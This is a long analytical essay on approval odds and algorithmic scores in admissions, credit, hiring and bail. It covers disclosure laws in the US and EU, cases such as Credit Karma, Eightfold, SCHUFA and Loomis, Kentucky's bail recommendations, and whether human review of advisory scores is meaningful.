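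Suppose Ana and Ben each apply to one of two schools, X and Y, which have one seat each. Ana values X at 90 and Y at 10, Ben values X at 55 and Y at 45, and they know each other's preferences. If neither knows who has the better number, Ben applies to Y, because a guaranteed 45 is better than a 50% chance of 55. Ana gets X, and their combined value is 135. If the numbers are public and Ben's is better, he takes X and gains 10, while Ana gets Y and loses 80. Since each of them has the better number half the time, making the numbers public lowers the combined value to 100 on average.

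Earlier research found that revealing lottery numbers always increases the share of students who get a place, but it assumed that all students rank the schools in the same order. Naghizadeh and Wang drop that assumption and find that the share can rise or fall. Their proofs cover students who list only one school, although simulations suggest that the share can also fall with longer lists. New York now lets students list as many programmes as they like, so the effect there may be small. Nobody has measured it with real applications.

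The same reasoning applies less often to an office that approves everyone who meets a standard. A benefits office with no limit on approvals can tell any number of people that they qualify without making the odds inaccurate.

### Credit offers and the Credit Karma case

Loan and credit-card websites offer the closest commercial equivalent to approval odds. A borrower enters her details, the site runs a check that other lenders don't see, and she gets a list of products with her chance of approval beside each. This can spare her a formal application that would be rejected and recorded on her credit file. Under SCHUFA's published formula, for example, repeated recent applications lower a person's score.

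A site that earns a commission when an applicant takes out a product has a reason to make the applicant's odds look high. A school authority has no such incentive, and it has to deal with any families it misleads.

The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, brought a case of this kind in 2022 against Credit Karma, a website that offers free credit scores and advertises loans and cards. The commission alleged that Credit Karma got people to apply by telling them they were "pre-approved" and had "90% odds", and that lenders then refused almost a third of those who applied for pre-approved offers. If the odds had been 90%, lenders would have refused about one in ten. The commission also alleged that the company knew from testing that "pre-approved" attracted more clicks than "excellent" odds. Credit Karma disputed the allegations but agreed to pay $3 million.

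If the alleged figures are right, many of these borrowers might have applied even if they had seen the true odds, since a two-in-three chance is still good. But they would have known they were taking a risk with their credit files, and some would have compared other lenders first. In principle, a site can easily check for this problem by counting how many of the people it showed 90% got the product, as long as lenders report their decisions back to it.

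### Published rules and human judgment

School-choice odds are easier to estimate than most approval odds because the rules for ranking applicants are known. Chilean university programmes announce how much weight they give to each test and to school grades, and the system ranks applicants by the resulting score. A student who knows her score needs only to guess the cut-off, which depends on who else applies. Last year's cut-off is usually a fair guide, unless the programme has suddenly become popular. New York can likewise estimate odds by re-running its matching procedure and counting the results.

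When a reviewer makes the decision, the system has to predict how that person will read a file, which New York doesn't attempt for programmes with auditions. Two equally accurate models of one university's decisions put nearly three-quarters of applicants in different deciles, so an applicant near her 5% line might apply if she saw one model's odds but not if she saw the other's. Counsellors who spoke to The Hechinger Report found Naviance's graphs most useful for large state universities and less useful the more a college looks beyond grades and scores, because the graphs don't show who was an athlete or a musician.

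Withholding odds can discourage people too. Kapor (2024) notes in *Transparency and Percent Plans* that colleges may learn more about an applicant by weighing her whole file, but that the resulting uncertainty may deter people from applying. An applicant who doesn't know whom a college usually admits might assume that people like her never get in. Rough odds could correct that impression, as long as the display makes clear how rough they are and what the system leaves out.

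### Who loses when the odds are wrong for some groups

Odds can be right on average and still mislead one group badly. Suppose 1,000 people see odds of 4%. The true chance is 3% for 800 of them and 8% for the other 200, whose main strengths the system doesn't record. If everyone applied, reviewers would approve 24 of the first group and 16 of the second, or 40 in all, so the 4% figure is accurate overall. If applying costs 50 and the prize is 1,000, an application at 4% odds returns only 40 on average, so everyone stays away. That is the right choice for the 800, but each of the 200 gives up an average net gain of 30.

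A group shown odds that are too high also loses, because its members pay for applications that are not worth sending. The office can count their refusals, but people shown odds that are too low leave no record if they never apply, and the office may conclude that they weren't interested.

Applicants who rely most on the displayed odds are likely to suffer most when the odds are wrong. A student with a good counsellor, or with parents who went to the same college, can check a discouraging number against what those adults know. In Mulhern's study, disadvantaged students responded most strongly to Naviance, which helped them when its graphs pointed towards four-year colleges but would hurt them if the odds were too low.

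Calibrated odds don't protect applicants from unfair reviewers. Suppose an office approves 8% of applicants from one group and 3% of equally qualified applicants from another. Odds of 3% would be accurate for the second group, and members who decided not to apply because of them would save themselves the effort. But the office would also receive fewer applications from people it treats unfairly, and so fewer complaints. Before showing odds to applicants, the office should compare predicted and actual approval rates for each group, especially near the odds at which people decide not to apply. It should then find out whether any gap in approval rates between groups is due to qualifications or to its own reviewers.

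## What applicants are entitled to see by law

School authorities in Chile and New York chose to tell families their chances. The main American and European laws on screening systems don't require employers or lenders to do the same. They mostly let people find out details of a refusal afterwards, such as whether the organisation used a system, what data it relied on, the main reasons or, less often, the score. American lenders have worked under such rules the longest.

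### How Americans gained access to their credit scores

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to regulate companies that collected information about people and sold it to lenders, insurers and employers. According to the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Senator William Proxmire told his colleagues that one such company had files on 45 million people. He said the files included details of their drinking and adultery, and that much of the information came from conversations with neighbours. The Act gave people the right to learn what was in their files and to dispute it.

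For decades this right did not extend to the credit scores that lenders saw. When Congress amended the Act in 1996, it specified that credit bureaus did not have to disclose "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". California passed a law in 2000 that gave consumers access to their scores, particularly mortgage applicants, and in 2003 Congress gave all consumers the right to buy their credit score from a bureau, along with the main factors behind it. Since 2011, a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit score has had to include the score in the refusal notice for free.

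An American who is refused a loan has rights under two laws. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell her its decision, and must give her the main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the name of the bureau and a free copy of her file. She can dispute anything in it, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

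These rules would probably not entitle a loan applicant to see the lender's approval odds. The Act defines a credit score as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as default, whereas approval odds predict the lender's decision. Unlike most job applicants, she can look up her score before she applies, but she has to guess how a particular lender will treat it.

### Eightfold and the claim that a hiring score is a consumer report

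The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers reports that employers buy. Before ordering a background check, an employer must notify the applicant in a separate document and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a chance to respond. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's hiring scores should come with the same rights.

Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through web pages with "eightfold.ai/careers" in their addresses. She did not get an interview. The complaint alleges that Eightfold scored her and that nobody gave her a copy of the result or told her she could dispute it.

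The score at issue, which Eightfold calls a Match Score, runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. According to the complaint, which relies on Eightfold's published descriptions, a language model first compares the applicant's CV with the job. The system then adds features such as overlapping skills, the applicant's likely next job titles and similarity to people who have done the job well. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, combines these into a ranking. Eightfold says in its marketing that the outcomes it learns from include interviews, offers and hires. If so, a score for "likelihood of success" partly predicts whether employers will approve someone, which makes it closer to approval odds than its name suggests.

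The case depends on whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. The Act defines this as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to third parties. The plaintiffs say Eightfold does this when it combines an applicant's CV with data from elsewhere and sends employers the result. They point to its privacy policy, which they say lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources.

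In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information applicants have provided. Company spokesperson Kurt Foeller has also said, "We do not scrape social media and the like" (quoted by Jacobs, in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*). TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports the company by comparing it to a database seller, which doesn't become a reporting agency when customers store personal data in its product.

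That comparison works well if each employer's scores depend only on its own records and the CVs it receives, but less well if Eightfold uses data on one employer's applicants to help score another's. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, made a similar distinction in guidance. It advised that a company could count as a reporting agency if it generated scores with data from other employers or public sources, or collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm. The Trump administration rescinded the guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw reports, so the plaintiffs can still use its reasoning but can't cite it as current regulatory guidance.

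The court may also have to consider exemptions. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) mentions one for information that concerns only a company's own dealings with the person. That exemption would be hard to apply to an applicant who has never dealt with Eightfold except through an employer's website.

Kistler and Bhaumik filed the case in a California state court in January 2026, and Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists it under a federal case number. The latest published account, Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*, says the two sides finished their written arguments on the motion to dismiss on 9 July. The court then cancelled an August hearing and decided to rule on the written arguments alone. It had not ruled by early October, and no court has yet decided whether a match score is a consumer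 report.

If the plaintiffs win, the most useful right for applicants would be the right to a copy of the report, which an employer must provide before rejecting them. The general right to see one's file might not cover the score, because the 1996 exception for "predictors" is still in the Act. But if the score is all or part of the report, the employer's copy must include it.

According to Mondaq, employers would owe this copy as soon as their software rejects someone. They would have to notify a large share of applicants, whereas they now send such notices mainly to the few whose background checks turn up a problem. Some employers may not have the score to send, because the vendor holds it or has deleted it. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so 100,000 unlawful reports could cost $10 million to $100 million.

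### California's access right and Colorado's stalled law

California regulates automated decisions through privacy law. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They cover decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare, but only where technology replaces or very nearly replaces human judgment. A business must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. If someone asks afterwards, it must explain why it used the system, how the system processed their information and what part the output played in the decision. It normally has 45 days to reply and can leave out trade secrets.

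Under the rules, the explanation may include the output, so an applicant might receive her score but can't count on it. She could also use California's general right to see personal information, which the state's attorney general said in 2022 covers inferences a business has drawn about someone. Neither right helps much with bank loans, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial laws already cover. Colorado's act covers some of the data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

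Applicants in Colorado may be unable to rely on the state's new artificial intelligence act when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state passed a broad act in 2024 and later postponed its start from February to June 2026. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act, and that the state replaced it with a narrower one in May. According to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), published in mid-November, the suspension also applies to the new act. It will last until the court decides whether to grant xAI a preliminary injunction, which xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to request.

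If the state can enforce it, Colorado's act will give refused applicants more rights than most other American laws do. The organisation must explain the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, people can also ask for the personal data the system used, correct factual errors and request "meaningful human review". Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so an applicant who gets no reply can complain but can't sue under it.

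The attorney general's more detailed draft rules, published in August, would require a notice to include the principal reasons for the outcome (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). Ogletree, an employment-law firm, quotes the draft's example of an employer telling a rejected candidate that an automated score was "equally weighed" with her interviewers' scores. Ogletree also notes that an organisation unable to explain the reasons accurately would be breaking the rules, which could make it risky to use a system that its vendor won't explain.

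The example shows why knowing a score's weight is not enough. Suppose a candidate needed an average of 3.5 out of 5, and the system gave her 2 while her interviewers gave her 4. The automated score led to her rejection. If the marks were reversed, she would have been rejected because of the interviewers' score, but the employer could still tell her only that the two scores were weighted equally. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026), the draft would also require employers to reveal any "inferences, scores, or missing information" that led to the decision. If "scores" means the actual numbers, an applicant could tell which score led to her rejection. She might also learn that the system had no record of her reference.

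Connecticut's rules, which start in October 2027, mostly cover the period before a decision. According to Sheppard, employers will have to tell applicants the system's trade name, its purpose, the kinds of data it analyses and how it assesses them. This information would have helped Kistler, whose main clue that Eightfold was involved was a web address. But the notice doesn't include the applicant's score.

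### Access and explanation in the European Union

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicants can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which should generally include any score attached to their name. They can also have errors corrected. If a decision was fully automated, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", request that a person intervene, and contest the result. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted "automated" broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA. Organisations must normally reply within a month, free of charge, but can take two more months for complicated requests.

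For years it was unclear how much explanation "meaningful information" required. The Court of Justice answered the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information firm, had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. She asked how the firm had reached that result, and it resisted giving details, partly because it considered them trade secrets.

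The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the firm might satisfy the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Citron and Pasquale had asked for something similar, although they wanted people to be able to test several changes themselves.

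The Court said that if the firm claims information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant can see. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would endanger a business secret, but the Court ruled that a country can't have such a blanket rule. Applicants gain a neutral judge of secrecy claims, but they may need to go through a long legal dispute to get one, and few people would do that over a €10 phone contract.

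Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a decision isn't fully automated. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, university admission, public benefits and credit, to make a decision with serious effects on someone. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". An admissions officer who reads a score and then rejects an applicant could therefore have to give this explanation. The article doesn't mention the score itself or set a deadline for the reply, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

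It is uncertain when applicants can start using Article 86. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, including the duty to tell people that they are subject to such a system. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the article depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, and organisations may reply that the classification doesn't yet apply to them.

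### One refusal under each law

Suppose a private employer buys approval scores from an outside company, and its software rejects everyone below 35% before anyone reads the files. An applicant scores 30%. She has only two years of relevant experience, and an outdated online profile makes it look as though she was out of work for 14 months. With the correct dates she would have scored 45%. The system has no record of her strong reference.

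In most American states today, she would probably receive only a short rejection email. The table shows what she could get under each of the laws described above if it applied to her and were in force.

| Law | What she would receive | When | Would she see the 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if hiring scores are consumer reports | A copy of the report, including any wrong dates in it | Before the employer rejects her | Yes, if the score is in the report |
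| California's rules | How the system processed her data and how the employer used the output | On request, normally within 45 days | Possibly |
| Colorado's act, with the draft rules | The decision, the system's role and the main reasons | Within 30 days of the refusal | Possibly |
| GDPR | Her data and an explanation of how the system reached its result | On request, normally within a month | Usually |
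| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no set deadline | Not necessarily |

The American rule on consumer reports is the only one in the table that guarantees her the information before the rejection. But many employers wait about five working days after sending the report, while the reporting agency has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and the employer doesn't have to keep the job open. In Colorado or the EU she would learn about the dates later, but she could ask for a person to reconsider her application, and that person might read the reference.

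None of these laws would have entitled her to see the odds before she applied, when knowing them could have saved her the effort or prompted her to update her profile. Seeing the 30% afterwards could also mislead her, because that figure came from a time when reviewers read every file. Once the employer started rejecting everyone below 35%, her chance with the wrong dates was zero. An accurate forecast would have been 0% with the old profile and 45% with a corrected one. The employer would have had to disclose the cutoff as well as the score to give her that forecast.

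Under the GDPR, an applicant could try asking for her score while her application is pending. But the score would not exist until she had applied, and the employer could reject her well before its one-month deadline to reply.

### Reasons or a number

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons for the decision. A lender can't say only that an applicant failed to reach its qualifying score. She can do little with a score of 30%, but if she learns that a 14-month gap counted against her, she can see that the dates are wrong. Reasons can also reveal that a system relied on something irrelevant or unlawful. Without them, she may mistake a percentage for a judgment of her ability, when it only reflects how past reviewers tended to decide.

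The main objection is that reasons don't show how close the decision was. Suppose an employer rejects two applicants and gives both the same reasons, "limited relevant experience" and "a gap in employment". One scored 34% and the other 2%. The first missed the cutoff by a single point, and an equally accurate model might well have passed her. She has a good case for asking for a review, and she should probably apply for the next vacancy. The second would be better off looking elsewhere. Neither can tell from her letter which position she is in.

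The reasons a lender gives for denying an application can also depend on how it chooses them. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with everyone who applied.

| Factor | Her points | Average for people who only just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 20 | 26 | 18 |
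| Payment record | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 32 | 38 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant loses the most points on her payment record (10), then on time in her job (6). Compared with all applicants, she loses the most on debt (8), then on her payment record (7), and her time in the job is above average. Two lenders with the same system and file could therefore lawfully give her different main reasons. If they also showed her the points, she could see that her payment record mattered in both comparisons.

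When a person makes the final decision, their reasons may differ from the system's. A reviewer might ignore the employment gap and reject the applicant because her covering letter was careless. An explanation of the score would then lead her to fix the wrong problem, which is why the Colorado draft and Article 86 cover the decision as well as the system's part in it.

The Court of Justice's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case could give both sides some of what they want. If the employer told our applicant that she would have passed with the correct dates, she would know that fixing them would be enough, without having to interpret a percentage. But how useful this is depends on who picks the example. Two more years of experience might also have taken her past 35%, and an employer that mentioned only this would be telling the truth without revealing that it had rejected her over a mistake.

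## When a non-binding score decides in practice

An organisation that has to explain a refusal often says that its score was only advisory and that a person made the decision. The distinction matters legally because some rights apply only to decisions made by a machine. It also matters when choosing whether to show reviewers a score, because the argument for showing it assumes that they remain free to disregard it.

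### What makes a decision the reviewer's own

Suppose the example office's screen now recommends refusing every applicant with approval odds below 35%, and a reviewer refuses our applicant, whose odds are 30%. For this to be the reviewer's own decision, the reviewer needs the authority to approve her anyway, time to read her file, and access to what the system doesn't record, such as her strong reference. The reviewer should also have reasons for refusing that could be given without mentioning the score. And someone has to be accountable if the refusal is wrong. Otherwise the office can blame the software, and the vendor can say it only sells advice.

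Calling a score "non-binding" gives reviewers only the formal authority to overrule it. A reviewer who may approve anyone but has two minutes to read a 20-page file can rarely use that authority well.

Still, the admissions officers and the Colorado child-protection teams did not simply follow their advisory scores. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticises researchers for assuming that people rely uncritically on advisory tools, when judges differ widely in how closely they follow them. An "advisory" score can therefore be one that reviewers mostly ignore or one that decides most cases. It seems to matter whether reviewers see only a prediction or also a recommendation about what to do.

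### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The best evidence on recommendations comes from Kentucky, where a court employee phones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money bail. In 2011 the employee could also tell the judge how likely the defendant was to miss court or be rearrested, based on a 12-question checklist.

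McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces the checklist. Someone with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), an earlier misdemeanour (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. If the court also could not verify that the person had enough income to live on, the score rose to 14, or high risk. Judges heard only whether the risk was "low", "moderate" or "high".

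In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. The checklist stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation had to give a reason, but "flight risk" was enough.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this change in the law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. In a sample of about 131,000 first bail decisions, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. This was an increase of about 50% from a starting rate of 31%. The risk levels were already available before the law, so the rise is larger than we would expect if scores influenced judges only by informing them.

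The recommendation may not explain the whole increase. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. To allow for this, Albright looks at defendants close to the boundaries between levels:

1. After the law, judges were 12.7 points more likely to release defendants without money bail if they scored just below the high-risk boundary than if they scored just above it.
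2. Before the law, this gap was already 6.5 points, because judges could hear a different risk level on each side and more of the people above the boundary had felony convictions. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 points.
3. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the recommendation is the same on both sides, so a change in the gap there suggests that judges were paying more attention to the levels. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases.
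4. Correcting for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

Just above the high-risk boundary, judges released only 16% of defendants without money bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions by roughly 30% to 40% in these marginal cases. The 50% figure for marginal cases, which McKay also gives, comes from an earlier version, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024).

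Another check uses people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero. Their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even though judges hardly needed a checklist to see that they were low-risk.

This was a natural experiment, not a randomised trial, and had less than three months of data from before the law. It measured the first bail decision rather than time in jail. An issue brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, partly because judges varied so much in following the recommendations. Both findings can be true because a defendant who could have afforded bail would have gone home either way.

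### Cover for mistakes

Albright explains the result with a model in which judges worry about blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If she sets bail that a harmless defendant can't pay, nobody will ever know that he would have behaved well. In the model, she requires money bail when

chance he stays in jail × cost to her of jailing him < chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

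Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if she requires bail money and a 20% chance of misconduct if she doesn't. She rates how bad each outcome would be for her, giving 30 to jailing him and 100 to being blamed for his misconduct. Requiring money then has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 30 = 15, and releasing him without it has one of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so she requires money. If a recommendation to release him lowers the blame to 60, the expected penalty for releasing him falls to 0.2 × 60 = 12, and she releases him even though her estimate of his risk is still 20%.

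Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) offers some support for this from another setting. Just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so the extra compliance did little for public safety.

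Blame may not be the whole explanation. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, and a few may have followed it to avoid that small effort. Others may have thought they should respect an elected legislature's wishes. The data can't separate these motives, but none of them involves learning anything new about the defendant.

Turning a prediction into a recommendation also requires choosing a cut-off. Kentucky recommended leniency for 90% of defendants, although judges had been releasing only 32% of the low- and moderate-risk ones without money bail. According to Albright, a cut-off that matched existing practice would have recommended leniency only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. The legislature wanted more leniency, but the same checklist could have supported a much harsher recommendation.

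Loan officers face a similar imbalance, because only their bad approvals come to light. A recommendation to approve could protect an officer who takes a chance on someone, while one to refuse could make approval look reckless, even if she has seen a strong reference. The Kentucky evidence covers only lenient recommendations, so the effect of harsh ones on applications is an inference.

The example office also differs from the courts because it has only 200 places, whereas judges can release as many people as they like without money bail. A recommendation at the office would mostly change who gets a place rather than how many people do.

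### Why white defendants benefited more

Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk were about equally likely to avoid money bail. According to the 2024 version of Albright's paper, the law raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. After the law took effect, judges treated white defendants more leniently than Black defendants with the same score and recommendation.

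If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap across all defendants was 9.3 points, so judges widened it by departing from the recommendation.

Most of the difference in the law's effect on the two groups was between judges. It shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed each judge to respond to the law differently. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants followed the recommendation less, and their response was about 4 points smaller for every 10-point increase in that share. Earlier research on Kentucky, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that differences in how judges treated their own defendants also contributed.

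An employer could have the same problem without any prejudiced reviewers. If one branch follows recommendations to interview people and another ignores them, applicants at the second branch miss out on interviews. If the two branches serve different populations, the company will have an unintended gap between groups that it would miss by checking each reviewer separately.

### How organisations make advice binding

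An organisation can call a recommendation "advisory" while making it harder for reviewers to override than to accept. The most common way is to require reasons only from reviewers who override it.

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 60 files. Reading a file takes seven minutes and explaining an override takes ten. If she overrides six recommendations, she finishes exactly on time. If she overrides 12, she finishes an hour late or leaves nine files unread. Nobody has told her to agree with the system, but she can finish on time only if she accepts at least 54 of its 60 recommendations.

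The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool shows how hard it can be to tell whether advice is optional. IPIC recommends which immigration action staff should consider next. *Decision notice* (2024), from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, sets out the Home Office's description of the tool during a freedom-of-information dispute. By that account, staff can accept or reject each recommendation, have no targets for doing either, and are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in another system.

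Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws a different conclusion from the training materials. Officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have more time to switch from rejecting to accepting than the reverse. According to a statement that Privacy International published, lawyers for some migrants say officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons.

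The ICO accepted the Home Office's account, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold documents, not investigating how carefully staff checked each recommendation. The requirement to explain rejections may also have an innocent purpose, since the explanations could help managers find faulty rules. The two sides disagree about what IPIC does. The Home Office says it only prioritises cases and never recommends granting or refusing an application or bail. Privacy International says the training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and cases under the scheme for EU citizens. It has since complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool (2025).

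Requiring a supervisor's approval makes it even harder for reviewers to disagree with a score, because they have to persuade someone else. Allegheny County's call screeners needed this approval to dismiss the highest-risk reports, yet they still noticed some of the faulty scores. They kept using their own judgment under the rule, perhaps because supervisors were willing to listen, but reviewers whose supervisors usually refuse will soon stop asking.

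In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computerised interview to put each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. Staff could change a profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The explanations it gives include lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to how the government had set the rules for collecting the data.

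Targets for agreeing with a score are the most direct form of pressure on staff to follow it. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families allege that the US health insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to cut off care for older people leaving hospital. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care. The families say managers expected staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, which for a 20-day stay would allow a difference of less than five hours. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it serves as a guide. In February 2025, a federal judge let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

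A reviewer who has to write a reason, find a supervisor and miss a target to override a score has much less freedom than one who faces only one of these pressures, although an organisation could describe both as having the final say.

### What the law counts as a human decision

European data-protection law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice considered what effect a credit score had in practice. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

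The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman could have asked the bank for an explanation it didn't have, while the scoring company, which did have one, would have had no duty to give it to her. The ruling fixes this, but the Court didn't specify how much reliance is "strong", and a lender could rely heavily on the score when refusing loans but not when approving them.

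In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court focused on the decision-maker's reasons. Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS risk score. The court upheld the sentence, ruling that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also explain what other factors support the sentence. The court required written warnings too, including that COMPAS predicts the behaviour of groups and that its maker keeps its method secret.

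The duty to give independent reasons is the stronger safeguard, since a warning based on the court's wording had no significant effect in Vaccaro's experiment. But this duty is hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but people who have already seen a score can't easily know what they would have decided without it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties, which start in December 2027, help make disagreement possible, but a system can satisfy them even if its reviewers almost never disagree with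 it.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. California's privacy rules are more specific and require a reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

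Suppose an employer's reviewer may override any recommendation, but spends 30 seconds on each CV and almost never overrides one. The table gives the likely result if each test applied to that employer.

| Test | What it asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Does the organisation draw strongly on the score? | Probably yes, if the score leads to the refusals |
| *Loomis* | Do other factors independently support the decision? | Fails unless she records such factors |
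| AI Act, Article 14 | Can the person overseeing the system understand and override it? | Could pass |
| UK | Is the human involvement meaningful? | Doubtful |
| California | Does she understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority? | Fails if she doesn't analyse the rest of the CV |

California's definition comes closest to covering authority, time and information, although it mentions time only indirectly. None of the tests requires the organisation to name the person responsible for mistakes. An employer could satisfy California's rule with a well-trained reviewer even if rejected applicants had no way to contact that person.

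### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He begins with evidence that people are bad at this job. They often can't tell when a prediction is wrong, and warnings and explanations don't reliably help.

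If that is right, a rule requiring human oversight doesn't provide the protection it is meant to, but it still makes the tool easier to defend. An agency can adopt a flawed system and answer its critics by saying staff have the final word. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker who had little chance of noticing the error rather than on the people who bought or built the system.

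Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, by showing that it suits the decision at all and producing evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification. This would move responsibility from the reviewer to the institution.

The best reply is that human reviewers sometimes catch errors, as Allegheny's staff did, and that removing the reviewers would be worse. A reviewer can also listen to an applicant who says the dates in her file are wrong. That has some value even if human review doesn't improve accuracy on average, because the applicant gets a response that addresses the facts of her own case.

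But this reply supports only particular oversight arrangements. A recruiter with 30 seconds and a summary has neither the records nor the earlier training that probably helped Allegheny's staff. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable, although it would be expensive for small organisations. A ten-person office can't run a large trial before buying software, but it could rely on a vendor's tests elsewhere, though only if the reviewers in those tests had similar files and a similar amount of time.

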